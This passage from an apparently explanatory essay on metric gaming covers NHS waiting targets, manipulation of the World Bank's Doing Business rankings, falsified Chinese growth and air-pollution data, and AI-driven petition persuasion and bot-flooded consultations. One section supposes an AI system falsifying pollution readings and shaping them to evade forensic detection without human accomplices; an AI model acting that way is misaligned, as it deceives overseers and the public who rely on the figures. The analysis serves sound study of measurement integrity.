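Scotland gained control of its health service in 1999 and did not copy the English regime. It kept a 12-month limit on waits for hospital treatment, but it published no figures for individual hospitals and did not threaten managers who missed the limit. England set a limit of 18 months for March 2001 and then lowered it by about three months a year, to six months by the end of 2005.

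Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, treated this as a natural experiment. They measured how much waiting changed in England after 2000 and subtracted the change in Scotland over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed equally in both countries. The proportion of people on the list who had waited more than six months fell by six to nine percentage points more in England than in Scotland. Six points was about a fifth of the 1997 proportion. For waits of over a year, the fall was about 60%.

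Hospitals could have produced some of this by manipulating their waiting lists, so Propper and colleagues repeated the analysis with discharge records, which neither government used to check performance against the targets. These records are close to a *held-out measure*, a second measure of the same construct that is kept away from those who optimize the first, although hospitals compiled them too. English waits fell less clearly in the discharge records than in the published figures, but the estimated advantage over Scotland was still about six points.

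The Scottish figures were flattering too. They left out patients who had put off treatment and some whose cases doctors considered a low priority. In December 2002 these exclusions removed 28% of the people waiting. The published figures showed hardly anyone in Scotland waiting more than a year, but counting the excluded patients, Scotland had not met its own limit. Many of the exclusions may have been reasonable, but the list still looked better than patients' experience of it, even though the government imposed almost no penalties.

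Shorter waits could also have come at the expense of other patients, as in the eye clinic. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) looked for signs of this in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*. Relative to Scotland, the average wait for planned treatment fell by 13 days, and the wait at the 90th percentile (which only one patient in ten exceeded) fell by 55 days. The quarter of patients treated soonest waited about a day longer. Hospitals admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment, with no drop in emergency admissions and no sign that they sent people home sooner. Death rates within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, and by 2.1 points for heart attacks.

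The falls in deaths are weak evidence that the targets helped. Someone having a heart attack doesn't join a waiting list, so other differences between the two countries probably explain at least the fall in heart attack deaths. A comparison within England is more convincing. Propper and colleagues measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would break the limit unless treated within the next three months. A one-point rise in this share led to almost 1% more admissions. None of the death rates they examined rose significantly with pressure.

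Hospitals under more pressure also took more people off their waiting lists. The same one-point rise led to about 2% more suspensions, which temporarily stopped the count of a patient's waiting time, and about 2.5% more removals. Propper and colleagues think this was either better management of the lists or too small to affect patients' health overall. They acknowledge that a patient removed from the list may never have received hospital treatment, and that measures based on treated patients would miss any harm that followed.

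### Conditions that helped the waiting targets

The waiting-time targets seem to have improved the service despite some gaming, while the target for new eye appointments did serious damage. One reason for the difference is probably that shorter waits are part of what patients want. Bevan and Hood borrow a distinction between indicators that work like dials, which measure performance well, and "tin openers", which only show where to investigate. Waiting time is closer to a dial than most indicators. A hospital's death rate is more of a tin opener, because it depends heavily on how ill its patients were, and surgeons can improve their own rate by refusing risky cases.

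The schedule also made some gaming unattractive. Under a fixed 12-month limit, a hospital could leave many patients waiting 11 months and still meet the target. In England the limit was due to fall again the following year, so those patients would soon be over it. Propper and colleagues found no such build-up. They suggest that advance notice gave hospitals a reason to reorganize for the long term. And because the government announced the schedule in advance, hospitals did not face harder targets because they had done well the year before.

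Another explanation is that doctors, managers and the public all thought waits were too long, so the target may have given staff a shared mission. That would help explain why people worked harder as well as why they manipulated less, but nobody has tested this directly.

Growing health spending also mattered. When Propper and colleagues controlled for staffing, the estimated effect of the English regime was smaller, though still in the direction of shorter waits. The King's Fund's *Strategies to reduce waiting times for elective care* also attributes successful reductions to several factors, including more supply and better management of demand. By June 2024, the English NHS was missing nine of its eleven main waiting-time targets, according to Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024). Nuffield Trust recommends fewer targets, based on how much care the service can provide.

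This evidence does not isolate the effect of the targets themselves. England combined falling limits on waiting times with published results and threats to managers' jobs, and Propper and colleagues say their method cannot separate the effects of these measures. The threats may have caused both the extra operations and the false ambulance times. If so, a government that removed the threats to stop the gaming would also lose some of the improvement.

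### Doing Business

The World Bank, which lends money to governments, published an annual report called *Doing Business* that scored countries on how much their rules burdened companies. The indicators included how long it took to start a business or pay taxes, and how well the law protected lenders and minority shareholders. Private-sector contributors in each country supplied information, and the Bank's staff turned it into a score and a rank. A separate list named the countries that had improved most.

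The Bank couldn't dismiss a finance minister, but the publicity made governments care about their rank. CFO, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes countries competing to improve their ranks. When Chinese officials complained about theirs in 2017, the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, encouraged them to make reforms that would raise it under the existing method. Governments could also pay the Bank for advice. Saudi Arabia had bought a lot of this advice, and after its disappointing result in the 2019 edition, the Bank tried to make the ranking a bigger part of those contracts.

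A reform that a government makes to raise its ranking can still be good. Someone who can register a company in two days instead of twenty is better off whatever the government's motive. But the score covered only some of the rules that affect businesses, and the data for China came only from Beijing and Shanghai, so its government could raise the national rank by making improvements in only those two cities.

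The changes that ended the index took place inside the Bank. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, reconstructed them from emails, building access records and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees. The Bank had hired their law firm, WilmerHale.

In the autumn of 2017 the Bank was asking its members for more capital, and it expected China to play a key part. In the draft of the 2018 edition, China fell from 78th to 85th because countries close to it had improved their scores more than it had. Aides to Kim asked the staff what would happen if they added Hong Kong's data to China's, and the staff found that China would rise to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. She had the staff test counting only the better of China's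 two cities, but applying that to every country would have raised some of China's competitors too.

A small group of staff then searched for data points that were open to reasonable doubt and that they could change without affecting other countries. They changed three, on starting a business, legal rights in lending, and taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point, returning it to 78th.

Machen and colleagues concluded that pressure from Georgieva and from Kim's office led to the changes. They found no proof that Kim had ordered the changes. Kim suggested that his staff might have mistaken his interest in the ranking for an instruction. Georgieva told Devex that she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role.

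In the 2020 edition, Jordan was due to top the list of most improved countries. According to the investigation, Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index who was by then a director at the Bank, told the staff to find a way to move Jordan down. An employee went to Jordan and confirmed its data were correct, so the staff raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Djankov said the idea had come from two other officials, who denied it.

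He also had the staff leave out some of Azerbaijan's reforms, because he suspected that its government had influenced the people who supplied the data. An internal check had confirmed most of those reforms, but he maintained that leaving them out was correct. His suspicion was reasonable, given how badly governments wanted to rise in the index. But the Bank had few written rules for handling such cases, so employees could not easily tell whether a manager was correcting for gaming or manipulating the result himself, and they had no clear rule to cite if they wanted to object.

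Paul Romer, the Bank's chief economist until January 2018, had warned about this weakness. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, he recalls his concern at how easily someone could manipulate the rankings. This is partly because a one-point change in score can move a country several places where many countries have similar scores. A government or a newspaper is likely to notice the change in rank rather than the change in score.

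Employees reported the irregularities internally in June 2020. The World Bank then paused the index and ordered several reviews. On 16 September 2021 the World Bank (2021) announced that it was ending the index and promised a new approach to assessing business conditions. The index's successor is B-READY. Machen and colleagues had recommended written procedures, regular outside audits and the release of the underlying data to independent researchers. They also wanted the Bank to keep rankings within the team until the report was final, so that senior managers could not react to a draft.

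### Pressure on the people who keep the metric

The people who compile and publish a metric can have a stake in the result, though most accounts of gaming concentrate on those the metric judges, such as hospital managers or the Saudi government. The World Bank wanted China's support for its finances, and it sold advice that looked more valuable when its clients moved up the ranking. In England, the government that set the waiting targets had promised voters shorter waits. Bevan and Hood suggest that a suspicious observer could see the lack of systematic audits as deliberate, since ministers who didn't look for gaming would not have to explain it. They note that Soviet supervisors, whose success depended on the same figures as the factories', tolerated gaming and sometimes encouraged it. Independent statistical offices can reduce this pressure, though somebody still has to appoint and fund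 them.

Outsiders may also find it harder to detect manipulation by the people who keep the metric. An ambulance trust records thousands of response times, so false ones can show up as a spike. The Bank's staff changed three defensible judgments about one country, which left no comparable pattern in the published scores. Discovery depended on employees who were willing to report the changes, and the team did not raise its concerns about the report's integrity with the department's management until Djankov had left the Bank.

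## China's cadre targets and falsified local statistics

Chinese officials have often controlled the offices that calculate the statistics used to judge them. The worst example comes from the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's industrialization campaign of the late 1950s. Local officials reported much larger grain harvests than farmers had brought in, because large harvests earned praise from their superiors. The central government believed the reports and took its usual percentage of the reported harvest for the cities, which left farmers with nothing to eat. *Juking the Stats* (Wallace, 2014) attributes a famine that killed about thirty million people to this over-reporting and the campaign's other policies.

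### How the targets work

The Communist Party appoints China's local leaders, known as cadres, and evaluates them through the target responsibility system. Each level of government sets targets for the level below, whose leaders sign contracts to meet them. Targets often increase at each lower level. A province that has promised 8% growth might ask its cities for 9%, so that it can still reach 8% if a few of them fall short. The cities might then ask their counties for 10%, which is two percentage points more than the province promised.

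The higher level of government scores the results and gives some targets more weight than others. A few are "one-veto" targets, classically birth control and social stability, where failure cancels every other achievement. Officials can make up points lost on other targets, so their incentive to hide a failure is strongest on the veto targets, which are the ones the leadership cares about most.

Officials with good results compete for promotion, and those with bad results risk demotion or removal. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) traces the emphasis on growth to party rules from the late 1990s, which required evaluators to consider economic development, growth in government revenue and improvements in living standards. A term lasts five years, but the average county leader moves on after about three, so a project that takes ten years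 to produce results mostly helps a successor.

Local statistical bureaus supply much of the data. By law they are branches of the National Bureau of Statistics in Beijing and follow its procedures, but in practice local governments fund them and decide which of their staff to promote. Statisticians who report disappointing growth therefore displease the officials they work for.

Leaders elsewhere also have reasons to exaggerate, but Wallace argues that this is harder in democracies. Voters have some idea of how the economy is doing because they take part in it, and a free press is more likely to expose a false figure. In *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, Nian (2023) considers the problem especially severe in China because the government relies so much on growth to judge local leaders and has few other sources of information, such as media reports and protests.

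### Growth figures

According to a leaked 2007 US Embassy cable, Li Keqiang, then head of Liaoning province and later China's premier, called the province's GDP figures "man-made" and unreliable. He said he preferred electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank loans. Railways charge by weight and banks charge interest, so exaggerating cargo or loans would cost somebody money. Campbell trusted Chicago's census over its vote count for a similar reason.

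Wallace applied Li's idea to 30 provinces between 2000 and 2009, subtracting growth in electricity consumption from reported GDP growth. A gap alone doesn't prove that officials inflated GDP, because an economy that moves from steel to services can grow without using much more electricity. But if officials inflate GDP to help their careers, the gap should widen when their careers are at stake. Wallace therefore looked at years in which a province changed its governor or party secretary, since outgoing leaders may want a promotion and new ones may want to look effective straight away.

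In those years, the gap was about one percentage point wider. It stayed about the same size when Wallace controlled for industrial growth, income and the size of the service sector. In quarterly data, the difference was between one and slightly over one and a half points. The evidence is modest because most of the annual estimates are significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large up to one time in ten. Wallace also notes that a new leader might report low growth at first, to show improvement later. Any leaders who did so would make the average effect look smaller.

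Good Authority's *Here's why it matters that China is admitting that its statistics are unreliable* describes a working paper that compared each province's reported growth with its target. Very few provinces landed below the target, and many landed just above it. As with the four-hour peak in English emergency departments, this pattern could have an innocent explanation. Officials who see that they will fall short can raise growth by approving another road before the year ends.

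Chen and colleagues started by comparing the sum of the provinces' GDP figures with national GDP, which the National Bureau of Statistics calculates separately, correcting local data with tax records, customs data and its own surveys. In the mid-1990s, the provincial sum was 4–6% below the national figure. Since 2003 it has been higher, and from the mid-2000s until 2017, when the data end, the excess was about 5%.

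The excess was concentrated in the categories that are easiest to exaggerate. On the production side, all of it came from industry. On the spending side, local and national figures for consumption, which come from household surveys, hardly differed, but local investment figures exceeded the national ones by about 13% of GDP in 2016. Investment is easy to overstate because officials report it project by project, and nobody can compare the total with companies' accounts. Since total spending has to equal total production, local bureaus then had to offset the surplus through net exports, which they did not measure but set to whatever value made the two sides balance.

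The national bureau knew that local figures were too high and corrected for it. To check whether it corrected enough, Chen and colleagues replaced official growth in several sectors with growth in value-added tax revenue. Local governments have little reason to exaggerate this revenue, because they would lose money. The corrections looked roughly right until 2007 or 2008. After that, local exaggeration grew but the corrections didn't. From 2010 to 2016, official growth before adjusting for inflation averaged 11.5% a year, while the tax-based estimate was about 9.7%.

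They also trained a statistical model on data from before 2008, when exaggeration was milder, to predict industrial output from indicators such as electricity, rail cargo, trade and satellite readings of night-time lights. A version covering 2010 to 2016 put average growth only about 0.6 points below the official figure. The two methods agree better for the years after 2013, when both suggest that officials overstated growth by roughly one to two points. It is fairly clear that official growth was too high, but the size of the gap depends a lot on the method. Even by the lower estimate of growth, the economy was growing very fast, so the boom was at least partly real.

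In January 2017, Liaoning's governor publicly admitted that local governments there had falsified fiscal data for several years. Liaoning then published a GDP figure about 22% lower than the previous year's. Inner Mongolia, where the authorities also accused former leaders of inflating GDP, lowered its figure by about 11%. These revisions offer a rare chance to compare forensic estimates with official admissions. Chen and colleagues had used their tax method to estimate that Liaoning overstated its GDP by about 9% and Inner Mongolia by about 15%, so they detected inflation in both provinces but ranked them in the opposite order from the revisions. The revised figures may not be exact either, because a new leader who can blame a predecessor for bad numbers has a reason to start from as low a figure as possible.

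The national bureau has tried to reduce local control. In 2012 it had firms start entering their data directly into its online system, though local governments still found ways to influence the entries. In 2019 it began to lead the calculation of provincial GDP, so provinces and the centre no longer produce rival totals. In September 2024, China's legislature amended the Statistics Law to strengthen supervision and increase the penalties for falsification. These measures make local falsification harder, but the national bureau also answers to politicians who want to announce good growth. Chen and colleagues note that when the bureau corrected the total, it did not publish corrected figures for each province, perhaps to avoid confronting powerful local leaders.

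### Blue-sky days

Air quality has a clearer record, because air pollution leaves physical evidence. The central government has ranked major cities on their environment since 1989, and in the 2000s it paid particular attention to "blue-sky days", on which an air pollution index stayed below 100. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, explain the scoring. From 2006 to 2010, air quality was worth up to 20 points in a city's environmental grade. A city got all 20 if more than 85% of days were blue-sky days and none if fewer than 30% were. In between, its points were

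20 × (p − 30%) / 55%,

where p is the share of blue-sky days. Each extra blue-sky day was therefore worth about a tenth of a point, up to about 310 days a year.

A city earned no points for reducing severe pollution to moderate pollution, although residents would breathe cleaner air. Moving the index from 101 to 99 earned as much as moving it from 300 to 99. A city just above 100 could earn the point by closing a factory for the afternoon, which would make the air slightly cleaner, or by falsely recording a lower number.

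Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily data for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010 and looked for a sudden drop in the number of days just above the cut-off, like the one after eight minutes in England's ambulance records. Closing factories can produce more days somewhat below the limit, but weather and traffic vary too much for it to produce a sharp break. About half the cities had such a break for PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres wide. Ghanem and Zhang found no such evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day counted as blue. Officials seem to have changed only the numbers that affected the count of blue days.

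Local officials also seem to have chosen which days to misreport pollution. Ghanem and Zhang compared pairs of similar cities in the same weather and found that suspicious reports were more common when visibility was high and the wind was low. Pollution builds up when there is little wind, which gives officials more reason to misreport it, and residents are less likely to notice a false figure on clear days. The comparison can't show which city in a pair was cheating, and Ghanem and Zhang call the results evidence consistent with manipulation rather than proof.

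The central government had also made compliance easier. In 2000, after increased car use had pushed cities over the limit, it loosened the limits for nitrogen dioxide and ozone and stopped counting a broader group of nitrogen oxides. These changes could improve a city's record without any falsification by local officials. The government did not include PM2.5, fine particles that seriously harm health, until 2012.

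A similar problem affected workplace and traffic safety, where the government set yearly ceilings on accidental deaths. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that municipal officials misreported these deaths in response to promotion incentives. Misreporting makes an official look better, and a mine may also escape inspection if its accident goes unreported.

### Automatic air monitors

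In 2008 the US Embassy in Beijing began publishing its own PM2.5 readings. They were usually worse than the official ones, and public distrust grew. Some of the difference was not due to falsification, since the city measured larger particles and, as Wallace notes, had moved its monitors towards suburbs with cleaner air. Respiratory Therapy's *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report Air Pollution in China* describes an analysis that found significant differences between local government stations and American ones in five cities. But differences between stations in different places are weak evidence of falsification, and the embassy and consulates covered very few cities.

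From 2012 the government connected monitoring stations to a system that sends readings to Beijing and the public in real time. Until then, local environmental bureaus had collected and submitted the readings without outside validation, so they could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. The government added equipment for other pollutants during the switch but kept the existing PM10 instruments, so any jump in reported PM10 on the day of the switch could not be due to the instruments.

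*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings just before and just after the switch to automated monitoring at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which was 35% of the average level after automation, while satellite measurements of haze and the weather did not change. Some cities could choose when to switch and might have picked a season with clean air, but the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in cities that switched on the government's deadline. In the year after automation, readings stayed roughly 24–32% higher than those of cities that had not yet switched.

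These results go further than the earlier test, which could only detect officials who changed readings near the cut-off. Greenstone and colleagues found a positive and statistically significant jump in 33 of the 74 cities they could analyse separately, and in 12 cities it exceeded 75 micrograms. They found no clear change for sulphur dioxide, which seldom determined a city's score. Poorer and more polluted cities under-reported more, but under-reporting was not clearly related to a measure of how many local officials had been convicted of corruption. This suggests that pressure from the targets matters more than officials' general dishonesty, although these are only correlations between cities.

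The switch also produced the reverse of a typical Goodhart failure. Satellites recorded a downward trend in haze from 2011 to 2016, but official PM10 figures rose in 2012 and 2013 as reporting became more honest. These figures made the air seem to be getting worse while it was improving. Reformers who make an indicator more accurate may have to explain why it looks worse, which is one reason officials may prefer to leave it alone.

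Residents seem to have reacted to the new figures. Online searches for face masks tripled after the switch, and searches for air filters rose by 17–20%. The government was publicizing air pollution at the same time, so better data may not explain all of the increase. But before the switch, many people probably took fewer precautions than they would have wanted to with accurate readings.

Automation stops officials from editing readings, but not from interfering with the air that the instruments sample. In 2016, police arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an who had stuffed cotton yarn into monitoring equipment, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). That December, China's highest court and prosecutors made tampering with monitors a crime. Other officials have sprayed water near the instruments. Greenstone and colleagues think such tricks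 are less common in routine reporting, and they found no break in the readings at the official limits after automation. The new system also flags stations that differ too much from their neighbours.

Pressure to manipulate data can also shift to numbers that the system doesn't cover. Inspectors in northern China found consultants who specialized in falsifying companies' emissions data. *E vs G*, a paper on environmental policy and company accounts, links the introduction of automatic monitoring to earnings manipulation by Chinese firms. If that link is causal, the reform made emissions data more reliable but earnings reports less so.

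### Petitions, hotlines and satisfaction scores

The figures closest to civic health have no independent check comparable to satellite data. Chinese citizens can petition higher authorities about the conduct of local officials, and for years those authorities counted petitions against the places they came from. A local government could reduce the count by resolving complaints, or by sending people to intercept petitioners on their way to Beijing and bring them home. Either method improved the figures in the same way. In 2013 the central government stopped ranking provinces by their petitions, which eased some of the pressure on local leaders, but they remained responsible for social stability.

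Beijing tries to give residents more control over how local performance is scored through its 12345 hotline. The city ranks districts and neighbourhoods by how quickly officials respond to calls, and by whether callers say their problem was solved and they are satisfied. Because callers report the outcome, an official cannot simply record that a broken lift works. But the office that handles a complaint usually knows who made it and may ask for a good rating, and a caller who expects to need that office again has a reason to agree. When this happens, the score partly measures how much residents depend on local officials.

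Compulsory participation is even easier to fake. The Communist Party's study app, Xuexi Qiangguo, awards points for reading articles and watching videos. After some workplaces and party branches began requiring regular scores from their members, programmers published scripts that collected the points automatically. A branch's perfect scores could then have come from members who used the app as intended or from members who ran a script.

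Independent surveys could provide a check on all these numbers. According to Wallace, however, China restricts surveys on politically sensitive topics, which is why the anti-corruption organization Transparency International left the country out of its 2013 survey. Even a well-designed survey may miss opinions that people prefer to conceal.

### Whether the targets select competent officials

Defenders of the system could accept most of this evidence and still argue that the system promotes capable people. *Promotion incentives in the public sector* (2015) summarizes earlier research showing that provincial and city officials who report high growth are more likely to be promoted. If growth takes skill, promoting officials for growth should favor skilled ones. Some falsification wouldn't change this, just as the highest-scoring of many outreach plans is usually good even when luck inflates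 its score.

The promotion record can't settle the matter because, as the same paper points out, these studies do not separate selection from incentives. Promotion may reward effort without revealing who is most able. The studies also rely on reported growth, so they can't distinguish skilled administrators from skilled falsifiers. Wallace notes that at the highest levels, political connections, education and revenue collection may count for more than growth.

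A more serious problem for this defence is that the cities with the dirtiest air also tended to hide the most pollution, so the metric's error was largest where true performance was worst. Random errors would only have made the competition less accurate. Majka and El-Mhamdi found that under a similar condition, selecting for a high score can amount to selecting for a low true value. Nobody has shown that Chinese air data meet their other conditions, and the mayor of a dirty city may have inherited its steelworks from a predecessor. Still, a ranking based on the old readings would have rated the most polluted cities too favourably.

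Higher-level leaders also get information through informal channels. Jiang and Wallace (2017), in *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, argue that these channels and formal reports can substitute for each other. Officials with personal ties to higher-level leaders falsify less, perhaps because those leaders already know them and judge them in other ways. These ties make the figures more accurate, but they also give well-connected officials an advantage, which competition on performance is meant to prevent.

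Adding more metrics has not solved the problem either. Chinese planners tried to create a "green GDP" that would account for the damage caused by growth, but failed. By 2012, debt, corruption and pollution had become serious problems, even though local leaders had spent years meeting their superiors' targets.

### From career officials to AI systems

A mayor who wanted more blue-sky days could give the job to an AI system instead of an environmental bureau. The mayor's incentives would be the same, but some of the limits on falsification would change. Wallace describes an official as weighing the benefits of false data against the risk of exposure and punishment. The officials in Xi'an were imprisoned, but an AI system has no career or freedom to lose, so punishment can deter only the people who use it. Those people may be able to say truthfully that they didn't know how it raised the count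 of blue-sky days.

When people falsify data, they also need accomplices. Someone has to leave out the hours with bad readings, and someone else may notice, as at the World Bank, where employees eventually reported what they had seen. If one AI system collects the readings, cleans them and writes the report, fewer people are in a position to object.

The forensic studies also relied on officials falsifying data clumsily. They changed PM10 but not sulphur dioxide, and reported too few days just above the cut-off. An AI system with access to these tests could produce a smooth distribution and adjust related figures to match. If local officials did prefer clear days for their false reports, they already took some care to avoid detection, and software could do the same with every reading.

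AI can also help auditors. Greenstone and colleagues trained a neural network on satellite data, weather data and PM10 readings taken after monitoring was automated, then used it to estimate what the earlier readings should have been. Its estimates were on average 29% higher than the figures cities had reported. Jiang and Wallace used machine learning to predict a plausible growth rate and compare it with the official one. Both methods need data that the people under suspicion do not control. A provincial government cannot change a NASA satellite's measurements, but it may well influence electricity or coal figures. Official statistics understated coal use for several years after Beijing ordered small coal mines to close for safety reasons around 2000.

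## Turnout, petitions and consultation responses as targets for AI outreach

In China, officials falsified numbers that they or their subordinates recorded. Turnout, petition signatures and consultation responses are harder to falsify in that way, because each one counts something citizens do themselves. Raising these counts requires getting more citizens to act or inventing fake ones, and AI could make both much easier.

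### What the counts stand for

Turnout is the share of eligible or registered voters who vote. People often read high turnout as a sign of consent, reasoning that citizens who had given up on the system wouldn't bother to vote. Turnout also matters for representation, since the result can't differ much from what the whole electorate wants when nearly everyone votes. But turnout doesn't show why people voted or what they knew. Someone who votes because the neighbours will ask about it may know no more about the candidates than before. The same is true of someone who votes to avoid a fine, although a rise in blank and spoiled ballots might reveal some of the people who came only for that reason.

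The turnout rate also depends on who is registered. If 60,000 of 100,000 registered people vote, turnout is 60%. An official who removes 10,000 non-voters from the register raises turnout to 67% with the same number of votes.

A petition count is used to measure public support, but it depends on both how many people agree with the petition and what share of them sign. Suppose 30,000 adults in the imaginary city want a new library and 10,000 want a casino. If 2% of each group sign, the library petition gets 600 signatures and the casino petition gets 200, so the counts rank the two correctly. If the casino's developer then uses an AI system to get 10% of its supporters to sign, its petition overtakes the library's with 1,000 signatures, though nobody has changed their mind.

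In a public consultation, a government publishes a proposal and invites anyone to comment. Officials want considered opinions, including objections they hadn't thought of. The number of responses is a poor measure of how useful they are. One resident who explains why a new one-way street would block ambulances can be more useful than a thousand who tick "disagree". The count also misses people who never heard about the consultation, who may be the ones the proposal affects most.

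### Two experiments on petition signing

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether a short conversation with an AI model can get people to sign a real petition. They ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 UK adults in total. Participants exchanged messages with a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6 for an average of about seven minutes.

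For most participants, the researchers instructed the model to persuade them to sign a petition without revealing this aim. The petitions came from campaigning organizations and covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the voting system. About a fifth were in a control group and discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling. Afterwards, participants could go to a separate website and sign with their name and email address. Only those who completed every step counted as having signed, so the experiments measured actions rather than intentions. The researchers explained the study to everyone at the end.

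The share of people who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second. Participants were also more willing to help the organization behind the petition. In the first experiment, for example, people who had raised money for it were 11.3 points more likely to leave the money there when they could switch it to another charity. A further test asked people to click up to 100 times to raise more money. It also showed an effect, but this depended heavily on one petition about child poverty.

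Support for the petitions also rose, by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment, a small but clear change. The AI models therefore had at least some effect on people's opinions, as well as getting them to sign.

However, the versions of the conversation that produced the most signatures did not reliably produce the most support. The first experiment tested 15 versions, combining five AI models with three types of instructions, and the correlation between their effects on signing and on support was 0.05. In the second, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

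These correlations don't establish that signing and support are unrelated. With so few versions, the results are also compatible with a fairly strong relationship. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. The eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, so there was little variation in signing to correlate with support.

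In some versions, the researchers told the model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence about the issue. In the first experiment, this raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a mixture of other instructions, but the two approaches had almost the same effect on signing. In the second experiment, the factual strategy was among the best of the eight at raising support and the worst at producing signatures. Versions in which participants said they had learned more also tended to change opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments, but they produced no more signatures.

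### Selecting messages by the number of signatures

Campaigns can easily test messages and keep the ones that work. A campaign that judged the eight strategies by signatures would drop the factual one first, although it was among the best at persuading people that the petition was right. The campaign would keep the combined strategy, in which the model could choose among all the techniques, such as emotional appeals, concrete plans for when to act, and a series of growing commitments. Dropping the factual strategy wouldn't do much harm on its own, because all eight strategies increased signing and the combined one won by a modest margin. But an AI system that tested thousands of messages this way might move much further from informing people.

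In the experiments, support rose mainly among people who didn't already agree with the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Hackenburg and colleagues connect this with the distinction between persuasion, which changes minds, and mobilization, which gets people who already agree to act. They cite a large field experiment on social pressure and voter turnout by Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008) as background for this distinction.

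Whether mobilization makes a petition count less accurate depends on what the count is meant to measure. If it is meant to show how many people agree, signatures from supporters who would otherwise have stayed silent make it more complete. In the library and casino example, if both campaigns had equally good AI systems and 10% of each side signed, the library would lead by 3,000 to 1,000, again the right order. The ranking goes wrong when only one side has an AI system or one side's is much better.

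Officials often read a petition partly as evidence of how strongly people feel. A signature that someone went out of their way to give is better evidence of strong feeling than one given after several minutes of skilled encouragement from an AI. If AI outreach becomes common, a petition with 100,000 signatures could reflect much weaker feelings than one of the same size did ten years earlier. Anyone comparing the two totals would miss a decline in political engagement if there had been one.

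There are good reasons to doubt that campaigns could get effects this large in practice. Participants were paid and stayed in the conversation, while most people would probably ignore an unsolicited message. Signing a petition is also easier than most political acts. Hackenburg and colleagues think the main obstacle for campaigns may be getting people's attention, rather than finding the right technique. Getting attention would be easier for a company or government whose AI system people already use for something else. If residents of the imaginary city renewed their parking permits through a chatbot, the city could end each conversation with a request to sign or comment.

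### From signatures to votes

Voting takes more effort than signing an online petition, and often happens weeks after any conversation about it, so a 20-point rise in signatures would not necessarily mean a similar rise in turnout. Still, political campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and some use software that lets volunteers hold two-way conversations with voters, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Some campaigns now reportedly use AI for these conversations.

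The paper's experiments show why AI might be attractive for outreach. In text conversations, AI models were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm at raising donations to Save the Children. They also changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and started replying almost immediately. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, so much of its advantage in argument seems to come from how much it can write. An AI system can also hold thousands of conversations at once, each of which would otherwise need its own volunteer.

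These experiments measured opinions and donations rather than turnout. To find out whether AI contact gets people to vote, researchers would need to assign it at random before an election and check official voting records afterwards. A survey about voting intentions wouldn't be enough, because a conversation that makes people feel they ought to vote could change their answers without changing whether they vote.

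Even if AI contact raises turnout, a campaign usually wants more votes for its own side rather than higher turnout overall. Suppose two parties in a city have 10,000 supporters each, and half of each group normally votes. One party uses an AI system that raises turnout among its supporters to 54%. Overall turnout rises from 50% to 52%, but the result represents the evenly divided city less well, because that party now wins by 5,400 votes to 5,000.

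If the party also persuaded some of its rival's supporters to stay at home, the change might not show in overall turnout at all. With 54% of its own side voting and 46% of the other, overall turnout would be back at 50%, but the party would win by 800 votes. Turnout broken down by party, age and district would be much more informative than the total. If both parties had equally good systems and used them only to encourage their own supporters, turnout would rise to 54% and the result would be a tie again, which most people would consider an improvement.

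An election office with a target for total turnout has no reason to favour a party, but it may still favour voters who are easy to reach. If it takes one conversation to bring back a regular voter and ten to persuade someone who has never voted, a system that maximizes turnout for a given number of conversations will concentrate on regular voters. Turnout would rise, but people who never vote would make up a larger share of those who stay at home.

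### The UK vaping consultation

Someone who wants to change a consultation result can use software to submit responses instead of persuading people to respond. In October 2023, the UK government consulted the public on plans to ban tobacco sales to anyone born in or after 2009 and to restrict vaping products. The eight-week consultation drew 118,756 responses. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that officials excluded 90,835 of these, or 76%, because automated programs had clearly submitted them.

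The programs were easy to detect. They sent data that didn't fit the order in which a person filling in the form would see the questions. Many responses were duplicates, and they arrived very quickly from a few internet addresses.

Excluding the automated responses reversed the result on disposable vapes. Of the valid responses to that question, 79.6% supported restrictions and 18% opposed them. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid*, all but two of the automated responses opposed restrictions. If every valid respondent answered the question, including the automated responses would have reduced support to about 19% and raised opposition to about 81%.

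The government could have reached the wrong answer by missing only some of the automated responses. The table shows what the result would have been in that case, again assuming that every valid respondent answered.

| Automated responses missed | Support for restrictions | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
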